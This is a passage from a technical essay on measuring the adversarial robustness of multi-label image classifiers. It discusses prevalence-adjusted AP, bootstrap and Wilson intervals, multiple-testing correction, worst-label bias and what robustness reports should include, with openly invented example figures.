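Each defence has lost one label, and B now has the higher mean. Boyd and colleagues proposed a rescaling that starts from the lowest possible AP instead of the chance level. It would give "person" a score of 0.35 with A, which looks like partial success.

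Another approach is to convert all labels to the same prevalence. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, shows how precision at a fixed recall depends on the ratio $r$ of positives to negatives. If $F$ is again the false positive rate,

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = r\,\frac{\text{recall}}{F}.$$

Multiplying $r$ by a factor therefore multiplies the odds on the left by the same factor. A precision of 0.04 at a prevalence of 1% becomes 0.51 at a prevalence of 20%. The adjusted precision gives a fairer comparison of how well the model separates images, but someone searching the original photographs for bicycles would still get 24 wrong results for every correct one.

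Precision-recall-gain curves adjust both axes. Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object that arithmetic averages of precision are not meaningful, which is an objection to AP itself as well as to mAP. They replace precision and recall with

$$precG = \frac{\text{precision}-p}{(1-p)\,\text{precision}}, \qquad recG = \frac{\text{recall}-p}{(1-p)\,\text{recall}},$$

and measure the area under the curve of $precG$ against $recG$. A model that predicts the label on every image has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 at any prevalence, so all labels share a baseline. Averaging along straight lines is also legitimate on these axes.

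For rare labels, though, precision gain can make a severe loss look mild. It equals $1 - \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{FP}{TP}$, where $p$ is the label's prevalence, so a small $p$ shrinks the effect of false positives. At a prevalence of 1%, a fall in precision from 0.90 to 0.04 lowers precision gain only from 0.999 to 0.76. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, 2019) calls the area under the precision-recall-gain curve hardly usable under extreme imbalance and illustrates the curves on fraud data with 0.3% positives.

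The area can even be undefined. Sutariya and Petersen explain that it starts where recall equals the prevalence, so the curve must have a point at or before that recall. If the highest-scoring image is a true positive, the first point for a label with $P$ positives has a recall of $1/P$. The prevalence on $N$ images is $P/N$, so the curve starts too late whenever $P^2 < N$. With 5,000 photographs, this affects labels with 70 or fewer positives, including "bicycle".

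If the top image is a false positive instead, there is a point at zero recall and the area is defined. A label-adding attack could make an undefined area defined by worsening the ranking. Sutariya and Petersen avoid undefined areas by starting the area at a higher recall gain. A robustness test would need to use the same starting point before and after the attack.

None of these adjustments can replace the raw AP. The most readable solution is to print each label's prevalence beside its AP, so that readers can see that an AP of 0.60 is no better than guessing for "person".

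### Intervals for each label

A label's AP is an estimate, and it can be very unstable if the label is rare. Bootstrapping measures this instability by resampling the test images. The tester draws 5,000 photographs at random from the test set of 5,000, with repeats allowed, and recomputes every label's AP. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of each label's AP values form an interval for that label.

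Each photograph should bring along both its clean and its attacked scores, so that every resample contains the same images in both versions. Suppose that clean and attacked AP each have a standard error of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.8, because some photographs are hard either way. The standard error of the fall is then

$$\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2-2(0.8)(0.05)^2} = 0.032.$$

If the tester resampled the two versions separately, it would be 0.071, more than twice as large. Pairing helps for the same reason when the tester compares two defences against attacks on the same photographs. If many images are frames from the same video, the tester should resample whole videos, since *Metrics reloaded* warns against treating dependent test cases as independent.

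Bootstrapping works poorly for very rare labels. If five of 5,000 photographs show sheep, about 0.7% of the resamples contain none, and AP is undefined for those resamples. Sutariya and Petersen prevent this by resampling positives and negatives separately when samples are small. But if the model ranks all five sheep photographs first, AP is 1 in every resample, and the interval runs from 1 to 1, which is far too narrow for an estimate based on five positives.

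The Wilson formula, which their toolbox uses, directly gives a confidence interval for recall. If a model finds 80% of a label's positives, the 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 0.96 with five positives, 0.67 to 0.89 with 50, and 0.76 to 0.83 with 500.

Many testers will want to set a minimum number of positives for each label. Sutariya and Petersen let the user choose the minimum group size. They built their own X-ray test set by sampling 35 positives for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, where enough existed. Sampling this way is better than dropping rare labels, though it changes their prevalence and hence their AP. Labels below the minimum should stay in the table with their counts and a warning.

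Testing many labels also produces false alarms. Suppose a tester flags every label whose recall is significantly below 0.50 at the 5% level. If the true recall of all 80 labels is exactly 0.50 and the tests are independent, the tester will flag four labels on average and has a 98% chance of flagging at least one.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Sutariya and Petersen apply, reduces the chance of any false alarm to 5%. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/80 and the next with 0.05/79, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

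The correction makes real losses harder to detect. If a label with ten positives has a true recall of 0.50, the model has a one in 1,024 chance of missing all ten, which is still above the corrected threshold of 0.05/80. The test therefore can't flag such a label even if the model misses every positive, and a label needs at least eleven positives to be flagged. Because an unflagged label may still have failed, the interval matters more than whether the label was flagged.

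Testers can avoid much of the correction by naming the critical labels in advance. If "person" is the only label under test, the significance threshold stays at 0.05. This doesn't apply if testers choose "person" after seeing the results, and Sutariya and Petersen give a similar warning about subgroups.

### The worst of many noisy estimates

The lowest of many AP estimates tends to be too low, because taking the minimum favours labels whose estimates fell below their true AP by chance. If all 80 labels had a true AP of 0.60 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest estimate would be about 0.48 on average. With the five labels of defence A, it would be about 0.54. The lowest AP therefore tends to be lower in a test with more labels, even when the defence is equally good.

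Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this effect in comparisons between groups of people. They simulated 5,000 people in 5 to 150 equal groups, and all six summaries of inequality that they tested, including the gap between the best and worst group, came out too high. For the variance between groups they derived the size of the error:

$$E[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \text{mean of the squared standard errors}.$$

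With 50 people per group and a true accuracy of 0.80 in each, the second term is 0.0032. The measured accuracies therefore have a standard deviation of 0.057, even though the true accuracies are the same. Subtracting an estimate of the second term from the variance corrects for this.

Ordinary bootstrap intervals don't solve the problem, because resampling adds more noise. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with the same true accuracy, the 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the true value in 1,000 repetitions. Correcting for the original noise alone did no better. Correcting for both sources of noise raised coverage to over 99%, and to between 93% and 95% when the groups really differed. Their formulas apply to proportions such as recall, so AP would need its own standard error estimate.

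Held-out data can show how bad the worst label is, which the variance does not. The tester splits the test images in two, finds the label with the lowest AP on one half, and reports that label's AP on the other. With 80 equally good labels and the errors above, the lowest AP on the first half would be about 0.43, because smaller samples are noisier. The same label's AP on the second half would be near 0.60. A real loss, like B's on "bicycle", would still appear in the second half.

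The held-out estimate tends to be too high, because the label chosen on the first half may not be the one with the lowest true AP. The simple minimum tends to be too low, so on average the true worst AP lies between the two, apart from a small bias in AP itself when there are few positives. Splitting the data also halves the number of positives, which makes the estimate noisier, especially for a label with few positives, like "bicycle". Swapping the halves and averaging the two results removes some of this noise.

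### What to put in the report

Much of the confusion over published robustness figures comes from missing details about how the test worked. A full report would state:

- which mAP it uses, including how it averages over labels, joins the points of the curve and handles ties, and which software computed it
- the threshold for each label, the data used to set it, whether the attack targeted it, and what happens to precision when the model never predicts a label
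- which images the attack changed, and whether the clean figures come from the same images
- the attack's budget, number of steps and random restarts, whether it tried to add or remove labels, and whether it attacked all labels jointly or one at a time
- the results for each label, with the number of positives and an interval.

The main table for defence B might look like this, again with invented figures. The precision and recall columns give the clean value and then the value under the joint attack, with a 95% interval for recall under attack.

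| Label | Positives | Clean AP | AP, joint attack | AP, label attacked alone | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.85, 0.74 | 0.88, 0.70 (0.68–0.72) |
| car | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.86, 0.72 | 0.84, 0.70 (0.67–0.73) |
| dog | 500 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.86, 0.73 | 0.84, 0.70 (0.66–0.74) |
| sheep | 250 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.87, 0.71 | 0.83, 0.70 (0.64–0.75) |
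| bicycle | 50 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.88, 0.25 | 0.84, 0.02 (0.00–0.10) |

The fifth column shows that "person" falls almost to chance when the attacker targets it alone, so B has a second weakness that the joint attack didn't expose. The last row shows that the attack mainly makes the model miss bicycles rather than report false ones.

With 80 labels, the full table can go in an appendix, and the main text can show the distribution of falls and the few worst labels. Researchers could also release the clean and attacked scores for every image. For MS-COCO, with 40,000 test images and 80 labels, that is 6.4 million numbers, which is a small file. Other people could then compute whichever summary they need without access to the model, because the toolbox of Sutariya and Petersen works from predictions and true labels.

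### The case for one headline figure

Publishing a single figure alongside the table makes it easier to choose between models. Lum and colleagues point out that developers may have to choose among hundreds or thousands of candidates, which they can't do by comparing bar charts. A single figure also limits cherry-picking. With 80 labels and half a dozen summaries, almost any defence is the best at something, and its developers could choose which result to headline after seeing them all.

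mAP is a reasonable choice for that figure. It covers all labels, has less noise than the worst label, and allows comparison with older work that used the same definition. Making the worst label the headline would encourage developers to sacrifice a lot of performance elsewhere for a small gain on one label, which might just be a rare label with a noisy estimate.

For A and B, the headline could read "robust mAP 0.60, worst label 0.60 (person)" and "robust mAP 0.60, worst label 0.04 (bicycle)", with prevalence-adjusted values beside them. A's raw APs are all equal, so "person" is its worst label only after the adjustment. In a real test, the worst-label figure should come from held-out images. This adds one number and one name to what papers already report, and a reader who cares about bicycles would know to avoid B.
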